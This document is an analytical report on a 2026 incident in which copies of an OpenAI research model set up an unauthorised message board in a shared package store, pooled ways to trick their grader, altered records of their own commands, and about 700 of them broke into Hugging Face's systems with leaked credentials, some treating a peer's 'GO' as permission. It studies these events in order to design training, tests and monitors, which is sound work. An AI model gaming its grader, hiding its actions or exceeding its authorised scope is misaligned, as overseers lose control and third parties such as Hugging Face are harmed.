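A developer could train four copies of one model on the same ordinary tasks. Two copies would also train with the collaboration tool, and two would not. In each pair, one copy would train with a package store that all its agents share, and the other with a private store for every run. The developer would then place agents from all four copies in new sandboxes that have no team tools but let them reach a shared venue none of them has seen before. Some agents would get solvable tasks, and others would get versions with an essential file removed. The venue would contain messages for some agents and be empty for others.

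| Explanation | Copies that should message most | Where they should do so |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from team training | The two trained with the collaboration tool | Even in an empty venue |
| Reward for using the board | The two trained with a shared store | Even in an empty venue |
| Impossible tasks and persistence | All four | Mainly on tasks with a missing file |
| Imitation | All four | Mainly where messages are already visible |

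If only the copy with both team training and a shared store messaged often, that would fit OpenAI's full account, in which team training provides the habit and reward strengthens it. The developer should compare agents after the same number of steps, because those with solvable tasks will finish sooner. It should also count first messages separately from replies, since only first messages show where the behaviour comes from.

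The main difficulty is that agents rarely write first. At a rate of one in 10,000 runs, a developer would need 100,000 runs in each condition to see about ten first messages. Longer budgets and more missing files would probably raise the rate. The developer would have to use another model, since OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July.

Until someone runs a test like this, the most reasonable reading is that several causes combined. Impossible tasks led agents to search, and some thought of asking others, perhaps because of team training. Visible messages then drew in more agents. OpenAI's records may also show that reward strengthened the habit, but the company has not published the score comparison that would establish this.

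### Rewarding agents that stop

To deal with impossible tasks, OpenAI is extending its use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward agents for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI already tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it cannot ensure that every task has an intended solution because there are so many and the infrastructure is so complicated.

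Suppose that passing a task earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An agent that stops on an impossible task gets 0, the same as if it had carried on and failed. It therefore loses nothing by trying a trick that might fool the grader, however unlikely the trick is to work. If the developer also gives s points for correctly reporting a broken task, and nothing for reporting one that works, stopping pays when

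chance that the task is broken × s > chance of passing by carrying on

For example, an agent might think its task is 80% likely to be broken, and that it has a 50% chance of solving it if it isn't. Carrying on honestly gives it a 10% chance of passing. If s is 0.3, a report earns 0.24 points on average, so the agent scores higher by stopping to report unless tricks would raise its chance of passing by more than 14 percentage points.

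The reward can also be too large. If an agent thinks its task is only 40% likely to be broken, it has a 30% chance of passing by carrying on. When s is 0.3, a report earns an average of 0.12 points, so the agent keeps working. When s is 1, a report earns an average of 0.4 points, so the agent gives up on a task it had a fair chance of solving. OpenAI wants its models to persist with difficult problems, so it has a reason to keep this reward modest.

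Grading also requires knowing which tasks are broken. Treating all 198 never-solved tasks as broken might teach agents to give up on problems that are merely hard. Developers could instead copy working tasks and remove something essential from each copy, so that they know which reports of broken tasks are correct. The missing protein file of 12 May created a situation much like this, and an agent trained this way might have reported the problem instead of asking other agents for help.

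Rewarding agents for stopping may be less effective when they are wrong about how they will be scored. OpenAI found that most agents on the July board had already got the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had got it, although OpenAI's version didn't. An agent with such mistaken beliefs may think a report won't be rewarded, so training would have to make stopping a habit that doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the grader.

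The remedy also does little to stop agents from communicating because it is useful. The agents on DSEWiki could have answered some of their questions honestly and still gained from reading other agents' answers. For such cases, OpenAI is developing training tasks meant to keep agents within their original permissions even when they discover new tools or meet persuasive peers. OpenAI announced these measures in August without reporting how well they worked.

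## How the July 2026 message board grew and organised itself

The July board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when an agent posted a message as the name of a new folder in OpenAI's package store: `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. METR, which investigated the board with the research group Redwood Research, explains most of the name. "PHASEONE" comes from the program the agent had to attack, and "ARV010841" identifies the flaw it was supposed to use. "NO_CONSUMER" means that nothing else in the program uses the faulty code's output, which is why the agent thought its task was impossible. "SEEK_IDEA" is a request for suggestions. The "zz" put the message near the top of the list, because agents read the store with a tool that listed names in reverse alphabetical order.

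### From one request to 1,200 agents

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Growth slowed in the second three hours, when only 23 more agents joined and the posting rate fell from about 396 messages an hour to 255. Perhaps most of the agents likely to look in the store that night had already done so.

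Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further sets on 10 and 11 July. Messages stayed in the store as agents came and went, so later arrivals found more of them. Posting peaked on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many budgets would run out together. Activity had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, although another group of agents later rediscovered the board.

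Agents had started another channel in the same store about five hours before the July board, but the board overtook it within hours. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the store in this period were on the July board.

### From questions to shared information

Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. Over the following days, messages that shared information and ideas came to dominate.

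| Kind of message, 7 to 13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results and offers | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic log entries | 3,115 | 4% |

METR's information category also includes greetings, thanks, apologies and simple acknowledgements, so it overstates how many findings agents shared.

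The subject of the messages also changed. In the early hours, agents mostly helped each other look for valid solutions, and some agents with the same task formed "exact task teams". Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its correct answers. Another later extracted the real answer to its own task and found that it matched the suggestion. According to METR, agents had a cheat that worked on every task four hours after the first message. By 10 July, most messages were about tricking the grader.

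Agents also held conversations. In one, an agent asked another for attack code that the second had mentioned. The second replied that its code was for a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work and listed what it would need to see.

Folder names have a maximum length, so agents that wanted to share a file had to split it into pieces and post each piece as a separate entry. Many agents had scripts to send the pieces and put them back together. This let agents share working code as well as descriptions of it. Between 7 and 13 July they posted 5,161 files this way, in 972,978 pieces, or nearly 190 pieces per file. In a copy of the board that runs to 19 July, METR found 5,855 files and could decode 77% of them; the rest were incomplete or damaged.

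### How the conventions arose

Nobody gave the agents a format for their messages. They chose their own names, often based on the number of their task, and many messages ended with a reply address. For example, the agent V8REG used the address `REPLY_zzANSWER_V8REG` to ask readers to start their replies with "zzANSWER_V8REG", so that it could find them by searching for its name. METR counted 24,778 replies that named a sender or a recipient, and suspects its strict counting rule missed many more.

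A newcomer could learn these conventions by reading a few messages. Mailboxes took longer to catch on. The first known one appeared on 9 July, with the announcement `zzNOTE_AIC71C_TO66040_OS2113_created_root_zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET`. This is a note from agent AIC71C to agent 66040, written at 21:13, saying that AIC71C has created a folder where others can leave messages for it. The agent explained that the main list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, but nobody ever posted in its mailbox.

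About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same problem and the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It created an inbox and told the others how to use it. A few minutes later it tried to leave a reply for 23619B, which was working on the same task, but 23619B had no inbox, so 23619E went back to the main list. Five hours after that, 23619B posted in 23619E's inbox, which held 12 messages by 11 July.

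About eight hours after 23619E created its inbox, a third agent set one up, and this time another agent copied the idea within seven minutes, reasoning that its own inbox would be shorter to read than the full list. The copier's inbox eventually collected 124 entries, and by the end of 13 July METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes. Mailboxes are a small case of the joint exploration problem, because creating one achieves nothing unless other agents post in it. AIC71C created an inbox, but other agents didn't post in it. 23619E had a partner on the same task with a reason to answer, which may be why its inbox survived.

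Other conventions dealt with shared equipment. An agent could write "HOLD" to ask others to wait or "VETO" to object to a plan, and an "owner" was in charge of a particular file or job. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared file, but the file disappeared while B was silent. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the single-writer rule. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and held off writing.

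Agents didn't always respect these rules. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then treated their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold, and a third noted that many agents were ignoring a hold it was still observing. Nothing enforced the rules, so they worked only if agents found the relevant message among thousands of others and chose to follow it.

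The board also let any agent post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off something nobody wanted. About half an hour later, an agent called CDA23 introduced digital signatures. It published a key that others could use to check its messages and kept private the matching key needed to sign them. By 10:00, agents using 19 names had published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. One agent planned to sign only high-stakes messages, such as permission to go ahead with a plan.

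A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not who that was, since an impostor could have published the first key under somebody else's name. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, the agents went from a case of mistaken identity to a working remedy in one morning.

### The founder and its successor

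About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer found that it had exactly the same task as the founding agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841. The newcomer had a much larger budget left and asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a compressed file of findings in pieces. The newcomer learned from the file that the founder had already inspected one part of the system, so it didn't repeat that inspection. The founder kept working for a while and later repeated another agent's experiment.

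The notes let the founder's work continue in a run that would last longer. The founder chose a reader and wrote the notes for it, unlike a laboratory that uploads a paper to an archive.

The successor soon began assigning work to other agents. It reasoned that the agents could form a broad coalition but were duplicating too much effort. In one early message it listed which parts of a line of research it and another agent should each take. It also appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run risky tests. Agents that accepted assignments often passed parts of them to others.

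METR estimates that the successor sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Its share of assignments was about 10% over the periods when it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample is small, the true proportion of agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

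Agents other than the successor sent about nine in ten of the assignments, and many agents were already working on the same projects before the successor organised them. The successor was more like a busy organiser in a volunteer project than a boss, so Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* overstates its control when it describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss. Other agents took on the organising role during the attack on Hugging Face, where they assigned participants to separate "lanes".

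### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the agents' search for information about the grader, which many of them hoped to find on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to obtain data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. About 700 agents took part. That afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

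### Progress and wasted effort

The board made possible some experiments that would have been useless to a lone agent. An agent never sees its own score, because its run ends when it submits an answer. Some agents therefore left behind scripts that would report to the board while the grader was running. The results could help only the agents still working. Early versions set off false alarms, for which their makers apologised, and most later attempts on 10 July failed. On 11 July, a dozen or more agents gave one volunteer suggestions and code, and the volunteer's script revealed only the beginning of the command that started the grader.

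The board also helped methods spread once an agent had posted them in a form others could easily use. At least three agents apparently found ways to alter the record of their own commands before the agent whose method caught on did. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after succeeding. The other two don't seem to have posted code with instructions, as the later agent did. METR suggests that this may explain why their methods didn't spread, but warns that its reconstructed times could be wrong. Nearly a hundred agents eventually reproduced methods of this kind.

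Attempts to understand resets went less well. Some sandboxes crashed and restarted without warning, and on 9 July an agent asked whether others had seen this. Agents hoped resets might help them get past the grader. One agent urged another to try to cause a reset. The second agent announced its test and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test, which probably saved several runs.

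Agents then proposed that resets happened when a sandbox ran out of memory, but dropped this idea when others reported resets without heavy memory use. After a cluster of resets on the evening of 9 July, an agent declared that they came at regular intervals and predicted the next for 20:20. The prediction was wrong, and others soon pointed this out. Two larger waves around midnight on 10 July surprised the agents. Another agent assumed that the gap between these two waves would repeat and persuaded others to hurry their plans before a third, which didn't arrive when predicted. Eventually one agent built an automatic log that posted to the board, and this seems to have revealed a minor detail of how resets worked.

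The agents made a more serious mistake in believing that the grader would check how they got their answers, an idea they took from the paper on ExploitGym. The founder passed this belief on to its successor, and agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task because doing so might disqualify them. If a newcomer with an impossible task followed this advice, it gave up its easiest way to pass.

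The agents corrected their predictions about resets because everybody could see when a prediction failed. They had no such feedback on their belief about the grader, since agents that submitted answers could not return to report their scores. The board probably made this mistaken belief more persistent, because each new agent joined a large group that already held it. But an isolated agent could have read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion, so the board may not have made the belief much more common.

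METR thinks that an agent of similar ability working alone would probably not have reached some of the board's milestones, even if it ran for a very long time. It also says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the check they imagined. Many runs had ended suddenly on 12 July, and METR doesn't know whether those agents would have succeeded with more time. Nobody has compared the board with an equal number of isolated agents, as Park and colleagues did for games and packing, so the number of messages is a poor measure of what sharing achieved.

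### Conventions in a controlled experiment

The July board happened once, so we can't tell from it whether another group of agents would have settled on the same conventions. Researchers can repeat a simpler experiment many times. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play a naming game, in which two players try to choose the same name without consulting each other.

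Most of the experiments used 24 agents and ten possible names, each a single letter. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random and prompted each for a letter. If the letters matched, both gained points, and if not, both lost the same number. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, including its partners' choices. Agents weren't told in their instructions that they belonged to a group, and they got no reward for agreement across the whole group.

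If agents choose evenly among ten letters, two agents match in one game out of ten. An agent that matches has a reason to use that letter again, which makes its next partner more likely to see it. Small leads grow in this way until every agent uses the same letter. Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Groups agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round with every model except the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, and so did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

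When the whole alphabet was available, the groups always settled on "A", because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. But groups also favoured certain letters when individual agents showed no significant preference in their first game. With only two letters available, agents showed a preference by their third game in every case.

The researchers traced this to how agents responded to their recent history. In one example, after a certain pattern of two failed games, an agent chose "M" 84.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two letters throughout that history, it chose "Q" only 45.1% of the time. An agent with no preference for either letter would have produced the same figure in both cases. The bias did not show in the first game because agents had no history to respond to, but repeated play turned it into a group preference.

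Ashery and colleagues then tested whether a minority could overturn an established name. They added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. Replacing a letter that groups tended to favour took a larger minority than replacing one they tended to avoid.

### What a shared model explains

Most of the agents on the July board were copies of one model, which probably explains how easily they understood each other. The founder's first message would puzzle almost anyone, yet other agents soon worked out how to use the board. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to lack essential context, and suggests this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A shared model could also explain why two agents invented mailboxes separately.

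The agents did not all have to be copies of one model, however. Among the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because they mentioned the board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. That model comes from the same company and may have had similar training, so this doesn't show how well an unrelated model would have done. But any capable language model should recognise words such as "ask", "hold" and "inbox", which are ordinary English.

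Other features depended on what happened between agents. The founder may have chosen "zz" because it had just seen something in the store called "zzhacked". Once its first message was there, other agents had a reason to use the same prefix, even if they would have picked a different one themselves. Two agents thought of the mailbox, but only the second found a partner that used it. Agents began signing their messages after a case of mistaken identity, although they could have started days earlier.

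Agents had started an improvised channel earlier on 8 July, and the two messages METR quotes from it are also written in capitals and short phrases. However, they use hyphens where the July board used underscores, and they begin with the sender's name instead of "zz". This fits the idea that the general style comes from the model and the details come from early messages. Two messages are very little evidence, though, and some of the difference may have a technical cause, since the channels worked differently.

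The July board began with a request for help, but *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports that agents on DSEWiki first posted lists of links useful for their tasks and only later began to message each other explicitly. If both groups of agents ran similar models, which outsiders can't confirm, what agents post first seems to depend on what they need and what they can already find.

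The naming game also shows that a convention can depend on both the model and the interaction between agents. Agents that showed no preference individually still developed one as a group, because copies of the same model responded to similar histories with the same bias. Asking one agent how it would label a message might therefore not predict what a thousand agents would do.

The comparison is limited because agents in the naming game remembered only their own last few games, while any agent on the July board could read every post. A convention could spread on the board from one visible example, as mailboxes did within seven minutes. The naming game also rewarded agents directly for matching, whereas agents on the board used common labels because the labels made messages easier to find.

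A developer could separate these influences by giving several fresh groups of agents the same harmless tasks, with an empty board for each group. If every group settled on the same labels, the model or the board's design would be the likely cause, whereas different labels in each group would suggest chance and early messages. The developer could then place one message with an unusual label on each board before the agents arrived, and see how many groups adopted the label.

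## How messages from other agents changed what agents did

Agents on the July board could usually tell what kind of message they were reading because its author had labelled it. Whether they should act on it was a separate question that depends on which of four things the message is.

A report states that something is true. A request asks the reader to do something but leaves the choice to them. An instruction tells the reader to do it. A permission tells the reader it may do something it would otherwise have to avoid.

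| Kind of message | Example of the sort found on the July board | What the reader needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A login has stopped working | Whether it is true |
| Request | Please share your notes | Whether helping fits the reader's own task and limits |
| Instruction | Hold your changes to this file | Whether the sender is in charge of the file |
| Permission | Go ahead with the test | Whether the sender has the power to lift the limit |

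A true report is useful whoever wrote it, but an instruction or a permission also depends on the sender's authority. Agents on the July board had very little authority. According to METR, the task instructions clearly told each agent to attack its assigned program only through one specific flaw, and said that other approaches would fail. The agents could agree on who would edit a shared file, but none of them could change the limits OpenAI had set. OpenAI itself couldn't have given them permission to break into Hugging Face, because it didn't own Hugging Face's servers.

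### When another agent wrote "GO"

OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent paused after reasoning that the user had asked it to attack the test program, not an outside company, and that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a hard deadline of six minutes. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another, which implies that the "GO" overcame the first agent's doubts.

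Before the "GO" arrived, the agent had correctly worked out what the user had authorised. The message contained nothing about the user's wishes, so it gave the agent no reason to change its mind. The deadline may also have mattered, since it left little time to consider who was entitled to decide.

The wording probably added to the confusion. Agents used "HOLD" and "GO" to take turns with shared equipment. During the attack, an agent preparing to copy a dataset from Hugging Face asked the others to hold. OpenAI quotes one that decided to respect the hold, wait for a "GO" and ask permission, apparently from the coordinator. Agents can properly tell one another when they have finished with equipment, but they can't authorize one another to act against another company.

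Some agents treated the lack of an objection as permission. METR describes an agent that had obtained login credentials for a cloud service. The agent noted that there were no holds and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It apparently concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to, even though they belonged to somebody else.

Other agents treated their peers' actions as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A report that peers are trying an approach may be good evidence that it works, but the peers had no more permission to use it than the agent reading the report.

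Even the digital signatures that agents introduced on 13 July didn't solve this problem. The agent that started them announced that future "GO" messages would need a signature. A signature can stop an impostor from issuing a "GO", but even a genuine "GO" from another agent can't authorise anything the sender wasn't allowed to do itself.

### How a search for a login became an attack

The attack on Hugging Face developed through a series of messages in which agents asked for less than what eventually happened. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the founder of the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful. METR reports that the founder then posted about the dataset, and some agents began looking for logins. The next morning an agent called 38148c took up the search, probably because another agent had assigned it the task. 38148c posted the logins that led to the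 break-in. Hundreds of agents joined after another agent repeated its method and posted the result.

The founder had wanted to see one dataset, but most of the agents that joined two days later were responding to the news that somebody had got in. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. At least one agent noticed this happening to itself, remarking that its task had been a security challenge but that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

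### Why so many agents joined

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly took part. Participation was about 20% when an agent confirmed that it could extract data, and climbed rapidly after that. Agents that arrived on the board during the attack also joined very quickly.

The 90% figure counts agents that took part only briefly, and it leaves out any agent that found the board, disliked what it saw and left within four hours. It therefore shows how agents behaved after working alongside others for some time. It doesn't show that 90% of all agents running the same model would have attacked Hugging Face if somebody had suggested it.

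To find out why agents joined, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that started during the peak hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. Each of the 100 could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
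| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The reasons add up to 367, or nearly four per agent. When the AI readers had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that it had no time to inspect these classifications in detail and that they may contain errors. It also thinks the two main reasons were hard to tell apart, because an agent might want to read another's records to learn how the grader had treated them.

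Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most apparently joined without being told to. But the board may have influenced the others too. If an agent reads about a successful break-in and then decides it might learn something about the grader, the message has changed its plans, even though the agent gives the grader as its reason.

Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. One agent, which became a main coordinator of the attack, had heard that a search of one set of records found nothing. It reasoned that other records might still contain something new, that it had a large budget left, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". An agent that expected to gain only from its own task would have had less reason to use its budget on such a small chance of finding something.

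### Agents that refused or held back

In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. Agents often described their own or others' behaviour as unintended, and one wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

These judgements seldom stopped the agents. METR describes one agent that worked out that another was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. A second agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk. It still used the credentials it had improperly obtained and kept investigating.

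In one case, an agent that had gained access to somebody's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving people, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, reasoning that the email would probably be unwanted and was outside the sandbox. The first agent accepted the veto and decided not to send the email.

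The veto shows that a message from a peer can make an agent more cautious as well as less. It came from an agent using the name 38148C. An agent using that name had earlier posted the Hugging Face logins and found the way to extract data. If it was the same agent, it was willing to break into a company's servers but not to deceive a person by email. Perhaps its training had made deceiving people more familiar to it as a kind of wrongdoing.

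Obeying a veto is also safer than obeying a "GO". If the sender had no authority, an agent that obeys the veto misses an opportunity, while one that obeys the "GO" may harm somebody. Agents could therefore reasonably accept a request to stop from almost anyone but accept permission only from the user or developer. But a mistaken or malicious veto could hold up legitimate work.

Agents on the July board did not always obey requests to stop. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's automatic updates were blocking another group's work and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

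### Helping at one's own cost

Some agents agreed to tests that might make them fail their own tasks. METR saw a number of these volunteers crash, break or end their runs while giving the others useful information. In one five-minute period on the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running, and another agent then warned the rest to abandon a risky test. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. METR didn't confirm that the test had caused the stops.

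Recruiters pressured agents that hesitated. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run a test that would probably ruin its task, reasoning that it "should obey collective". It later tried to put the test off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A noted that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that going ahead was fair. It decided to keep its promise, though METR could not confirm that it ran the test.

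A second agent, EARLY, had a very large budget left and worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. Other agents urged it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It agreed, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero. METR doesn't know how this test went. In another case, an agent gave the go-ahead only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", meaning the volunteer would have no way to recover the program it was supposed to attack.

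All three agents believed, or heard from others, that they had little chance of passing anyway. This came from a mistaken belief that the grader would disqualify agents that had seen the answer by cheating. They could have passed by submitting what they already knew, so they were risking far more than they realised.

A calculation shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose that a test would ruin the volunteer's task but raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 200 other agents. Between them they gain 2 points. If the volunteer gives their gains a weight of w compared with its own, it should agree when

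2w > its own chance of passing

An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing will volunteer if w is above 0.01, but one that knows it can pass by submitting the answer it has will volunteer only if w is above 0.5. An agent with only slight concern for the others could therefore volunteer because it falsely believes it will probably fail, and refuse if it knew the truth.

The agent that first suggested leaving scripts behind to observe the grader behaved much as this calculation predicts. As it prepared to submit its answer, it was more than 90% confident in the evidence for it. It considered an ambitious version of the test, but estimated that the risk to its own task might exceed 20% and thought the extra method would help in less than 5% of cases. It deleted the script minutes before submitting.

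Some agents helped when they had nothing to gain and something to lose. The agent that called its help "altruistic", for example, was leaving behind a script to observe the grader. A faulty script could have interfered with grading and caused the agent to fail. Such cases are harder to explain by supposing that the agent wrongly believed it had already failed.

These accounts are less reliable than METR's counts of messages. AI agents selected and summarised many of the episodes, and METR suspects they may have exaggerated how impressive or well coordinated the agents in those episodes were. METR's staff read some passages of reasoning themselves, but AI agents had usually picked those passages too, and the passages were hard to interpret without context.

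### Why no agent alerted a human

METR had an AI model search all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. The search returned ten results, of which between three and six were real. That is less than half of one percent of the transcripts. None of these agents alerted anyone.

The AI agent that analysed the cases found that two of the three main reasons agents didn't report problems were that they thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it. One agent considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this wasn't its task. Another identified a serious security breach at Hugging Face and considered whether it could notify somebody, but concluded that there was no user to tell. METR found that agents that saw no easy way to report did not look for another way.

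The third reason was that some agents reported to the board instead. One called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in a log, where another agent had probably put it. It seems to have considered the board a reasonable authority to turn to. But the agents reading the warning included those whose activity had caused the problem, and nobody outside the group learned of it.

The lack of a route for raising the alarm was a real obstacle, but it is probably not the full explanation. When these agents wanted something for their tasks, they had done weeks' worth of searching for workarounds in a few days, and at least one had found access to an email account. But using a stolen account to raise the alarm would also have been unauthorised, so an agent that wanted to behave well had no good option.

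Developers could test this by giving agents a simple tool for reporting problems to a person. If agents stay silent because they have no way to report problems, many more should report once they have the tool. If they think reporting isn't their job, the tool alone will do little, and developers will also have to tell them to use it. Some agents might start reporting because seeing the tool gives them the idea, which almost none of the agents on the July board had.

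### What experiments on peer influence can add

The July board had no comparison group, so it can't show how an agent would have behaved if the same suggestion had come in a different form, or not at all. Two experiments already described help somewhat. In one of them, Ashery and colleagues' naming game, minorities overturned an established name. This shows that agents adapt to their peers when they are rewarded for matching, but not that they will follow peers past a limit.

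By contrast, the o3 agents that Yadav and colleagues tested often withheld information their peers needed, so evidently not every language model will comply just because a peer asks. The internal research model may have been more responsive because of its training, or because its agents thought they could gain more from each other.

An experiment could compare the four kinds of message directly. Each agent would have a harmless task and an instruction not to open a certain folder. It would then find one of four messages from another agent:

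- other agents are opening the folder
- please open the folder
- open the folder
- you may open the folder

In half of the runs, the message would add that the folder contains something useful for the reader's own task, and in the other half, that its contents would help only other agents. Two more groups would get the same information from a file description, with no message from a peer.

If agents obey anything that looks like an instruction, the message "open the folder" should have the strongest effect, no matter who benefits. If they want a higher score, the promise of help with their own task should matter most and the wording should matter little. If they are loyal to the group, many should open the folder even when only others benefit, and more should if the sender belongs to a group they have worked with. With 200 runs in each of the ten conditions, the experimenters would have about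 an 80% chance of detecting a difference between folder-opening rates of 10% and 20%.

### Loyalty, obedience or the score

Without such an experiment, the July board supports three readings to different degrees.

The first explanation is that agents became loyal to the group. They wrote about peers and the collective, and some risked their own tasks for them. Loyalty could explain why agents helped others when they could gain nothing, but it explains the attack less well. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 21 mentioned helping peers as a reason for joining, while 97 wanted to know more about the grader. Agents may also write "we" and "our team" because everyone else on the board does, so such language is weak evidence of a stable attachment.

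The second reading is that the agents were simply obeying. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a message on the board can look much like an instruction. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training agents to collaborate could explain why they accepted assignments from peers. Obedience would also explain why one agent felt it should obey the collective, and why "GO" had an effect on an agent that had been hesitating.

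Simple obedience doesn't explain why so many agents followed their peers, because the clearest instruction any agent had was in its original task, which did not allow an attack on Hugging Face. Their peers' messages may have had more influence because they were more recent, or because many agents were repeating them. Agents also ignored holds and requests to pause when these got in their way, and most of those in METR's sample joined the attack without mentioning an assignment.

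The third reading is that agents were pursuing a passing score and used the group to get it. This best explains why so many joined when the attack began to succeed. It also fits the behavior of the founder's successor, which hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends shortly afterwards and it may have run out of budget. This reading does not easily explain why agents gave help when their own runs were about to end.

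Most of the agents that took part in the attack probably did so in pursuit of the score. Some may have overcome their doubts out of obedience, and some concern for other agents seems necessary to explain the help that required the most sacrifice. That concern need not have been strong, since many volunteers thought they had already failed. The overlapping reasons in METR's sample suggest that each agent may have had several of these motives at once.

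### Training agents to question their peers

Whichever reading is right, an agent should not let a peer extend its permissions. OpenAI is developing training tasks with persuasive peers to teach models this. It also said it was placing stricter requirements on alignment throughout a model's development.

OpenAI can't just teach agents to ignore one another, because it also trains and sells systems in which agents delegate work, and a sub-agent has to accept tasks from the agent that created it. The useful rule is that no agent can pass on more permission than it has. A coordinator may tell a sub-agent which part of a program to examine, but it can't authorize an attack on another company if the user has ruled that out.

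Training would therefore need pairs of examples with nearly the same wording. In one, an agent would receive a legitimate instruction through the collaboration tool and be rewarded for following it. In the other, it would find the instruction on an improvised board, or receive it from a coordinator exceeding its own limits, and be rewarded for declining. An agent trained only on the first kind might learn that anything phrased as an assignment is acceptable, while one trained only on the second might learn to distrust all its colleagues.

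The developer would also have to catch agents that cross the line. Suppose that following an improper "GO" raises an agent's chance of passing from 10% to 60%, and a pass is worth 1 point. If the developer detects a fraction m of these cases and deducts k points each time, crossing the line stops paying when

m × k > 0.5

The penalty has to be more than 2 points if the developer detects a quarter of the cases, but only more than 0.625 if it detects 80%. Every undetected case that leads to a pass strengthens the habit the developer is trying to remove, as happened when OpenAI's training rewarded agents for exploring their sandboxes.

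A test of the finished model should use peers, channels and wording absent from training. Otherwise an agent could pass by recognising the word "GO" on a message board while still obeying the same suggestion in a code comment. The test should also measure how often the agent refuses legitimate instructions, because a model that refuses every instruction would pass the first part.

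## What monitoring of agents' messages can and cannot show

Even a well-trained model may sometimes accept an improper "GO", so developers also need monitors that notice when agents exchange messages and work out what they are doing. A monitor has four questions to answer:

- Where are agents writing?
- What does a message mean?
- Who wrote it?
- What do many harmless-looking messages add up to?

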